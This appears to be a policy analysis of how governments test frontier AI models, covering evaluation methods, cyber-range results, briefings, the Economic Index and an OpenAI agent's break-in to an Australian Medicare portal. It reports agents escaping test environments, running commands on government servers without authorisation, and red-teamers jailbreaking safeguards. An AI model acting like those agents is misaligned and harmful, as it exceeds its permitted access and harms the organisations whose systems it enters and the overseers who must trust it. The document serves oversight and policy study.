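The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it without the developer. A government that held the weights could retrain the model to remove its refusals and ask it secret questions on government machines. But a thief who stole them would have the developer's most valuable product, and the developer could not take it back. Neither company mentions handing over the weights, which is not surprising given that risk.

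Deeper access can also make a model's defences look weaker than they are in practice. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would not have its internal documents, its monitors' reasoning or an account exempt from bans, and that UK AISI found some failures that would be much harder to find without them. This is a fair point about any single finding, but the testing is meant to find weaknesses before attackers do, and attackers have more time than government testers. UK AISI wrote in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations had benefited from the non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

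The developer decides which version of the model to send. In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer may keep training the model after sending it, so the released version may differ from the one tested. The institutes warned in 2024 that tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet might turn out differently.

### Security terms

The developer and the institute have to agree on how to protect the model and the findings, and they keep those terms private. OpenAI said it did special engineering work to give UK AISI deeper and more secure access. Anthropic said it shared internal documents with "trusted government red-teamers", people who attack a system to find its weak points.

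Testing a model could expose the American government's own secrets, because a good question about nuclear weapons may contain classified information and an ordinary interface would send it to a company's servers. The 2026 agreements support classified testing, which would presumably require running the model on a secured network, but NIST did not explain how this works or whether the government holds a copy of the model.

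Testers also have to keep the model contained. In the 2024 test, the model's commands ran inside a virtual computer sealed off from other systems. This precaution has become more important because tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic have led to security incidents (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

### Choosing the dangers to test for

The institute chooses which risk areas to test, within the mission that ministers or the White House have given it. The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet examined four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model that December, they examined only the first three. CAISI's work with OpenAI focuses on hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and other national security subjects. The NSA's threshold under the executive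 order concerns only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not count as covered.

Developers also have some say in the testing. OpenAI and CAISI set up a new kind of collaboration to find security holes in ChatGPT Agent. Insurance Journal reported that Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets and testing workflows with American government scientists. Shared tests save a small institute a lot of work, but a company that knows the questions may train its model to do well on them, even without meaning to. The British institute partly avoided this problem in 2024. It had privately developed 32 of the 47 hacking challenges it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model was much less likely to have seen those in its training data.

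### Running the tests

In 2024 the two institutes ran separate tests but worked together on the methods and on interpreting the results. They used four kinds of test, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The model answered questions with known answers. It also carried out tasks as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer. Scientists watched it work and asked it follow-up questions, and machine learning specialists tried to jailbreak it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a jailbreaking attempt in which four UK AISI experts try to make a chatbot give instructions for producing anthrax, and turn to a custom algorithm when it refuses.

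The agent tasks run in a loop. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it can use and a record of everything it has done so far. The model writes its reasoning and proposes a command. The software runs the command on the virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model completes the task or runs out of steps.

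Many things unrelated to the model's ability can go wrong in such a loop. For example, if the testers' software misreads a command, the model fails the task and looks safer than it is. The staff therefore first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand. They fixed the prompts and the software, ran the full set, then reviewed the results and wrote their report. They found and corrected a few more bugs during this last stage.

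To judge the results, the institutes compared the new model with three that were already available: its predecessor, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The comparison helps because a new model adds little danger if anyone could already get the same help from an older one. Some of the differences were tiny. On 40 public hacking challenges, the US testers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% and the best of the other models 35%. This works out at 13 challenges against 14. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 out of 40 it is

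√(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.07,

or about seven percentage points, so a gap of 2.5 points tells us nothing about which model is the better hacker.

The UK testers found that the new model solved 36% of challenges at what they called apprentice level, compared with 29% for the best of the other models. On public AI research tasks, in which an agent has to improve another AI model, it scored 57% on average and the next-best model scored 48%, where 100% is the best result humans have achieved.

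The biology results depended on the tools the testers gave the model. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse than human experts in every category but one. But when the US testers gave it software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences. Without the software, the testers would have reported a less capable model. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and warned that a user who spent more might get better results from the model.

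### Feedback, then publication or silence

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attached a disclaimer that nobody should take the results as a sign of whether the model was safe to release. The decision to release it was Anthropic's, and the newer American agreements also leave that decision to the developer, as The Next Web noted when the government announced them.

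By 2025, government testers were working with developers throughout testing rather than sending a single report at the end. UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype of OpenAI's safeguards, which OpenAI strengthened between attacks, and the two met about once a week. Anthropic communicated daily with government testers during critical phases. Both companies have described changes they made as a result, and both wrote that sustained work finds more than a one-off test does.

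The government side usually decides what to publish, although confidentiality terms may let the developer influence the decision. The 2024 report came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. UK AISI chose not to publish its findings on biology. It has not explained why, but an attacker could use detailed results to learn which kinds of help a model is good at giving.

In the United States, the White House now decides whether assessments are published. Officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally. It was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government also finalized a voluntary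 testing framework in August but did not release it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). When outsiders hear nothing about a new American model, they therefore can't tell whether CAISI found no problem or never received the model.

### The Claude Mythos Preview tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still publishes some of its test results. Its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, are a good example of what a government can learn from testing. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise.

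The first was a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill, and a real attack requires many steps in a row across several machines.

UK AISI therefore built a practice network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first looking around to taking over the entire network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It finished the attack in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

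Anthropic then gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed to complete that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

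It is tempting to conclude that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as good at attacking networks. However, ten attempts are very few. Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. The chance of exactly k successes in ten attempts is then

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. For three successes, the lower end of the standard 95% interval is the p at which three *or more* would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the p at which three *or fewer* would happen only 2.5% of the time. The results are very wide:

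| Model | Range | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The first two intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). So six successes in ten attempts do not establish that the newer version was better. The success on Cooling Tower makes an improvement more likely, though UK AISI did not publish how many attempts the first version made there.

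The exact rate may not be what matters most to a security official, because a single success proves that the model can carry out the whole attack, and an attacker can try more than once. Even if the true rate were 7%, the bottom of the interval, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about half the time. At 30%, at least one would almost always succeed. This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts and shuts the attacker out, though a real company might well do so.

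The main weakness of the test is that UK AISI told the model to attack and put it inside a network with no defenders, where setting off an alarm had no consequences. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted the same limit for OpenAI's model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a reason not to treat a score on an undefended network as a forecast of real-world harm, but it isn't much evidence that the models are harmless, since GPT-5.5 had not been out for long and attackers may take a while to learn how to use it.

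The May results also show the problem with testing early versions. UK AISI described its first round as pre-deployment testing, and if Anthropic had not sent the newer checkpoint, the public record would still be that Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and UK AISI itself concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates, even without a new release.

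More attempts would make the numbers more precise, but they are expensive. UK AISI would need about 96 attempts to reduce the margin of error to ten percentage points either way. At up to 100 million tokens each, those attempts could use nearly ten billion tokens for one model on one range. The token limit also affects the results, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

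UK AISI has also started to run out of hard tasks. It uses a set of smaller hacking tasks to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Only six of these tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth once UK AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the models succeed too often for the testers to calculate the measure. UK AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

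### Staff, money and workload

All this takes people and money, and the American institute, CAISI, has little of either. It counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if all of them came after the first agreements in August 2024. The number is hard to interpret because NIST included assessments done after a model's release and did not explain how much work counts as one evaluation, so an afternoon of multiple-choice questions might count the same as a month of attacks on a new model.

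CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. Even if it had spent its entire regular budget since August 2024 on the 40 evaluations done in that time, each would have cost only about $400,000 on average. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards alone in 2025, nearly three years of full-time work for one person, in addition to its work with UK AISI.

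The Mint column *AI oversight* puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. The Associated Press calculates that CAISI gets about one-eighth as much, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios probably differ because Transformer includes a government loan that brings CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million. The gap is likely to grow, since Britain's October 2026 Budget included another £120 million for UK AISI, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

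The British institute can also offer more continuity than CAISI. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISI is small, but Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But Chris Fall, who became CAISI's director in spring 2026, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since, and other staff have left.

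The TRAINS Taskforce makes up for some of the shortage by letting experts from other agencies take part in CAISI's evaluations, so CAISI doesn't have to employ its own specialists in every kind of weapon. These experts may also recognize secret details that a civilian tester might not. CAISI still needs permanent staff to build the tests and keep them working as the models change, because the taskforce's members have other jobs.

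The difference in resources seems to affect what the institutes find. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6 and with the Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. This could partly be because CAISI's findings are classified. But CAISI also has more work to do with less money. It has testing agreements with five American developers, and its remit includes foreign models and, at least in theory, coordinating the rest of the federal government on AI risks.

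## What do developers tell governments outside formal tests?

A test covers only the model a developer submits and the dangers the institute chooses to look for. Governments learn much of the rest from developers, in briefings and other exchanges whose content the developers mostly control. These exchanges can give officials early warning of what a new model can do, but they are a less reliable source of bad news. In 2026, OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website, and apparently no agreement required it to report the break-in.

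### What officials learn from a briefing

In a capability briefing, a developer tells officials or legislators what a new model can do and what that might mean for organizations such as power companies or hospitals. Technical information exchange is broader and can include research findings, internal documents and regular meetings between specialists. Both require less of the government than testing does, because it doesn't need a set of tests or many technical staff. The developer can also describe things that an outside test would not reveal, such as how customers are misusing a model.

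In a briefing, the developer picks both the subjects and the evidence. UK AISI knows how often Mythos Preview finished its practice attack because its own staff ran the attempts. An official who hears a success rate in a briefing can ask how many attempts there were and how much help the model had, but has to trust the answers. Companies could have reasons to understate or exaggerate what a model can do, since the same abilities that alarm officials can also impress customers. Officials can sometimes check a claim later by testing the model, but they are much less likely to notice a subject that the developer left out.

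### The April 2026 briefings in Washington

The best-documented briefings were in April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit security flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on the same day to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. OpenAI was releasing its own new hacking-capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers.

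A committee aide told Axios that the briefings covered recent models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo that accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. The companies presumably wanted the government's help with this, so the briefings served their interests as well as the committee's.

OpenAI said the session was one of several it held with House and Senate committees that week, along with a briefing at the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff. Less is known about what the companies told federal agencies, though Axios reported that both were working to give agencies access to the models. Access would be more useful than a briefing because an agency's experts could try the models themselves.

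Decisions are hard to trace to these briefings. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings help Congress ask the right questions. CAISI announced its three new testing agreements soon afterwards, but officials who were alarmed by Mythos Preview could have been reacting to Anthropic's public announcement. Committee members described a stronger reaction to another briefing, on jailbroken models, where they saw how such tools could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. One of them, August Pfluger, called the results of "a short amount of time typing in questions" very scary.

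By August, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the same committee's cybersecurity subcommittee had written to Sam Altman to request a briefing, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026) reports the request. OpenAI may have briefed other parts of the government by then, but these legislators evidently wanted to know more than it had told them.

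The British MoU of July 2025 raised the possibility of more regular exchanges through an information-sharing programme with UK AISI, which OpenAI described as new. It is unclear whether the programme started, and neither side had to announce it. The weekly meetings in 2025 don't show that it did, because they were part of the safeguards testing, which began two months before the MoU.

### The Medicare portal

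The Australian case is the clearest test so far of whether a developer will volunteer bad news. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

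The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

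The tabled documents show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
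| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, although it had better government contacts. In September 2025 it had requested a meeting between Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, and Katy Gallagher, who a year later was the minister responsible for Services Australia. The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* lists the purpose as AI projects and investment opportunities. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) adds that OpenAI had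 hired a lobbying firm in Australia, and that Marles had met Altman before the government heard about the break-in. Marles said he did not know what Altman knew at the time.

The government also lost time. Its staff rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office first heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. On 19 September, someone in Gallagher's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute, and he replied that he had not. Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

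An incident report is easier to check than a claim about a model's abilities, because the victim has its own records. Services Australia checked its logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI's email left out. But the victim has to know to look, and Stone points out that the developer holds almost all the evidence of what its agent did and why.

More details also became public over the following weeks. Marles first said that OpenAI's contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". One of the three belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the state's premier has since said an OpenAI agent accessed a research database there. By late September OpenAI had named four agencies that its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four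 agencies its models accessed*), and by the October hearing the count was at least five websites.

### What OpenAI told parliament

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said the lesson was to inform people even with partial information and to use the right channels. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not sent the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

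This last admission counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because the company searched for the incident and reported it even though it might well have stayed secret. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, and said it was spending over US$500,000 a day to review old records for more. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to notify New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours.

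Nine days after the hearing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a different rule. He said OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something", but did not commit to a deadline (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*). Waiting for confidence is roughly what went wrong in August. OpenAI could defend the four-week wait under Lehane's rule but not under the one Kwon gave parliament.

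### No agreement required a report

OpenAI's known agreements in Australia were about other things. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released emails about an infrastructure MoU between OpenAI and NEXTDC, a data-centre company. South Australia has also signed an MoU with OpenAI, which covers AI adoption, training and investment, according to techAU's *South Australia just inked a historic AI deal with OpenAI*. The best evidence that nothing else applied is that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying the government was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

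Anthropic's acknowledgement is more telling because it has an MoU with Australia. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected such an incident. He said Anthropic had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. The public promise to notify is useful, but it comes from Orr's testimony. The MoU doesn't include it and provides only for "technical exchanges".

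None of the five published MoUs appears to require incident reporting, let alone set a deadline for it. Google DeepMind's agreement with Britain comes closest, because it includes an exchange of information on emerging security risks. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes joint safety research and tools that find and repair flaws in software. British officials could learn a lot from such work without hearing about an incident, such as one of the company's agents breaking into a hospital's computers.

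Australia has decided to stop leaving reporting to companies' discretion. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the case, including one to consider mandatory reporting with time limits, and said it would legislate. As of early December, it expects to introduce the bill in 2027 and has not defined an "incident" or how "rapidly" a company must report one (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)).

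### What a reporting clause would need

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's fell short (The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*). That is a good start, but a usable clause would have to be more exact. The Medicare case suggests at least these terms:

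| Term | What to specify | Reason from the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Any unauthorised access by an agent, including in training and internal tests | Officials rated the break-in "low" in impact, so a clause limited to serious harm would have missed it |
| Start of the clock | The first reasonable suspicion | OpenAI spent four weeks establishing the facts |
| Deadline | A short one for a first notice and a later one for the full account | Partial information would have been enough to take the portal offline |
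| Recipient | A named contact on duty at all hours, with a copy to the safety institute | The email sat unread for almost 36 hours |
| Evidence | The systems reached, the method used and the logs, which the developer must keep | The agency had to check whether OpenAI's account was complete |
| Publicity | Who announces the incident, and when | Officials worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready |

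When a disclosure deadline starts probably matters most. Before Australia announced the break-in, an official in Gallagher's office had noted news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. These limits are less firm than they sound, because a company that decides when an incident is ready also decides when the six days begin.

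Even a strict deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the break-in, because OpenAI had not noticed what its agent was doing. A clause would therefore also need to commit developers to monitoring agents while they run, as Kwon says OpenAI now does.

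AI agents probe many websites without getting in, and an agency notified of every attempt might miss the serious ones. Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from OpenAI, while others want to know at once. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would suit both. Companies may hold back if they expect a regulator to use an early, incomplete report against them, so the Australian review recommended exploring legal protection for those that come forward.

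A reporting deadline in an MoU would be unenforceable, but ministers could see when a company had missed it, which they cannot do with a promise of "technical exchanges". OpenAI is already working with the Australian government on recommendations for reporting protocols, and the two could put a deadline in writing well before any law takes effect.

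## How is the shared economic data made, and what does it measure?

The economic dataset named in the British and Australian agreements is the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic makes it by having its own models sort samples of Claude conversations by the kind of task. The index is a detailed record of what people ask Claude to do, but a much weaker measure of AI use in a whole economy, because many people use other companies' products and Anthropic can't see what happens after a conversation ends. There is no public evidence that any government receives more of this data than the public can download.

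### From conversations to statistics

The process starts with a sample of conversations, which for the March 2026 edition came from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's country brief *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) also uses February data, from a million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

Claude then does the sorting, so staff don't have to read people's chats. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) explained that it asks Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts, including how complex the task is, how much Claude decides by itself, whether it succeeds, and whether the person is using Claude for work, study or personal reasons. *Comparing Theoretical and Observed AI Exposure*, an independent analysis of the British data (Coverdale, 2026), reports that Anthropic groups similar conversations with a system called Clio and drops any group that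 fails its privacy thresholds.

Next, Claude matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. A request to fix a bug, for example, might match the task of modifying existing software, which belongs to software jobs. Anthropic adds up the matches to estimate how much Claude use belongs to each occupation.

However, this step classifies the task, not the person, so a florist who asks Claude to repair her website adds to the computing total. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in 2026, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

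The Index also separates automation, in which the user hands over the whole task, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work through it together. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts as automation both plain instructions, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, in which the user sends the result back with a correction. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual therefore counts towards automation, although many people would call that working together. The headline split between automation and augmentation depends a good deal on how Anthropic classifies such exchanges.

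Finally, Anthropic breaks the results down by country and by product. It describes Claude.ai use as consumer use, and use of the API, which lets other software send requests to Claude, as mostly business use. Consumer use includes work, which accounted for 46% of Australian conversations on Claude.ai in February.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) found that 77% of business use through the API was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. The Australian brief covers only Claude.ai, so it probably understates how much Australian firms automate.

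### What changed in June 2026

Anthropic has published the Index since February 2025 and has added to it in almost every edition:

| Edition | Data from | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | August 2025 | Countries and US states; business use through the API |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | Five new measures, including task complexity, Claude's autonomy and success |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | An update on how use had changed |
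| June 2026 | Every day of a period that includes April and May 2026 | Hourly patterns, the type of output, a survey linked to use |

The move from one-week samples to daily ones is the most important change, because what people ask for depends on the date. Personal use makes up around 35% of chats on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Sampling only that week would have led to a large overestimate of how much people use Claude for tax.

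The calendar may have affected the Australian results too. In the February sample, coursework made up 7% of Australian conversations, which is low by international standards. Anthropic links this to income, since richer countries tend to have lower coursework shares, but most Australian universities were on summer break that week, while students in the northern hemisphere were in term. Future Campus' *AI Assisted Homework Helps Australia To Global Lead in AI Usage* (2026) reports that homework was the most common use in Australia in the June edition, at 9.3%. The two figures use different categories, so they don't prove the share rose, but they are a reason not to read much into a single week.

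The June edition also has a new classifier that labels what Claude produced. It found some output in 93% of chats, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Economists can learn more from these labels than from the topic alone, because a finished report may be more likely than an explanation to replace some paid work.

The label also reflects how much the product affects people's behaviour. When people write a blog post in the ordinary chat, or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, the typical conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which Anthropic built mainly for programmers, the typical blog-post session has one human prompt. If more office workers move to tools like Claude Code, the Index will record more automation even if they write the same things as before.

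### The usage index

Large countries naturally use Claude more than small ones. To correct for this, Anthropic calculates a usage index for each country, and El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* confirms that the formula was the same for the June 2026 data:

usage index = country's share of all Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

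A value of 1 means that a country uses Claude exactly as much as its population would predict. In February, Australia had 1.6% of all use and an index of 4.1, which implies that it has about 0.39% of the world's working-age people:

1.6% ÷ 0.39% ≈ 4.1

Adjusting for population can greatly change a country's rank. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reports that India ranks second in the world in total use, but 101st of 116 countries once Anthropic adjusts for population.

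By June, Australia's index had risen to 6.40, the highest of 121 countries. If its share of the working-age population was still 0.39%, its share of Claude use had grown from 1.6% to about 2.5% in roughly four months. That growth may be real, but some of it may be due to the new sampling method. An earlier Anthropic ranking had also put Australia at 4.1, and the jump came in the same edition as the new method.

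The index counts conversations, so it does not measure the share of people who use Claude. A few thousand people having fifty chats a day would raise it as much as a much larger number of occasional users. The index is also relative to the rest of the world, so Australia's would rise if Australians used Claude as much as before and everyone else used it less.

Anthropic uses the same kind of calculation for Australian states, with the national average as 1. New South Wales scores 1.20 and Victoria 1.19, while Western Australia, where mining is important, scores 0.68. The Northern Territory scores lowest, at 0.12, but its score is based on only about 16 conversations, so one busy user could change it noticeably. Australia accounts for 1.6% of a million conversations, or 16,000, and the territory accounts for 0.1% of those.

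### Findings for Australia and Britain

Australians use Claude for a wider range of tasks than most users do. Computing tasks make up a share of their use 8 percentage points below the global share, while management and office work make up more. Australians also seem to delegate slightly less to Claude. Tarre (2026) reports in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that 54.5% of Australian use in the June data was augmentation, compared with 51.4% globally.

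When Anthropic announced its MoU with Australia, it went further and called the country's use of Claude the most diverse among English-speaking nations. The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic measured diversity by how much of a country's use falls under its 100 most common tasks, where a lower figure means more variety. Australia scored 47.3%, the United States 47.7%, Britain 48.3% and Canada 50.2%. New Zealand and Ireland had too little data to include. With 16,000 conversations, the standard error of the Australian figure is at least

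√(0.473 × 0.527 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4 percentage points, which is the whole gap between Australia and the United States. Australia may well be more diverse than Canada, but nobody can say from this that it is more diverse than America.

For Britain, Coverdale combined the August 2025 data with official employment figures. He divided each occupation's share of British Claude use by its share of British jobs:

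| Occupation group | Use relative to share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 4.83 |
| Science | 3.81 |
| Education and libraries | 1.49 |
| The other 12 groups | Below 1 |

Computing accounts for 5.5% of British jobs but 26.8% of British use, as might be expected of a product popular with programmers, so a national average from the Index mostly describes a few kinds of office work.

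Coverdale also compared these results with an older ranking, by Edward Felten and two colleagues, of the occupations that language models should affect most. Lawyers topped that ranking but were well down the list for actual use. Coverdale gives their ratio as 0.28 in one place and 0.20 in another, both very low. Across all 15 groups, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.75. The interval includes zero, so it is uncertain whether the theoretical ranking predicted Claude use.

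### One company's customers

Coverdale points out that the Index contains no data on Microsoft Copilot, the dominant AI product in British legal services. British law firms could therefore use AI every day and still appear in the Index as slow adopters.

The same problem makes growth hard to interpret. Suppose that people in an industry make 100 million requests to AI services in a year, and one vendor receives 10% of them. The next year the total grows by 20% to 120 million, and the vendor's share doubles to 20%. The vendor's requests rise from 10 million to 24 million, which is growth of 140%. In general,

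vendor's growth = (1 + total growth) × (new share ÷ old share) − 1,

which here is 1.2 × 2 − 1 = 1.4. An official who saw only this vendor's data would think that AI use was growing seven times as fast as it really was. The error can also go the other way. If the vendor's share had halved instead, its data would show a 40% fall while the industry's use of AI was still growing.

Researchers at Warwick and Imperial found in anonymized bank and card records that Claude's share of British consumer spending on AI subscriptions rose from 7% to 29% between December 2025 and July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 74% to 53% (University of Warwick's *UK’s AI subscription surge*). Even if total spending had stayed the same, spending on Claude would have roughly quadrupled. Some of the increase came from customers choosing more expensive plans, and the records don't cover free use or licences that employers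 buy. Still, a British official who treated Claude's growth in those seven months as the growth of AI would have been badly misled.

Most of the published figures are also shares of Claude use rather than totals, so a share can fall while the activity grows. If Australian farmers doubled their use of Claude and everyone else tripled theirs, farming's share would fall.

### Employers, wages and outcomes

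The Index doesn't identify the user's employer. It also covers only API traffic that comes directly through Anthropic, so it probably misses many organizations that buy Claude from a cloud company. For example, Swindon Borough Council's tool for making documents easier to read, which Anthropic mentioned when it announced its British MoU, runs Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Its use presumably isn't in the Index, although this is the sort of public-sector use that the MoU is about.

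The wage figures come from American statistics on occupations, not from users. Marketing managers earn about $80 an hour in those statistics, so a shop owner in Manila who drafts an advertising plan counts as doing $80-an-hour work. In the June edition, Anthropic found that work conversations matched to better-paid occupations tend to use more computing power. This finding may still be useful for comparing tasks, but it doesn't show what any Claude user earns or whether their pay has changed.

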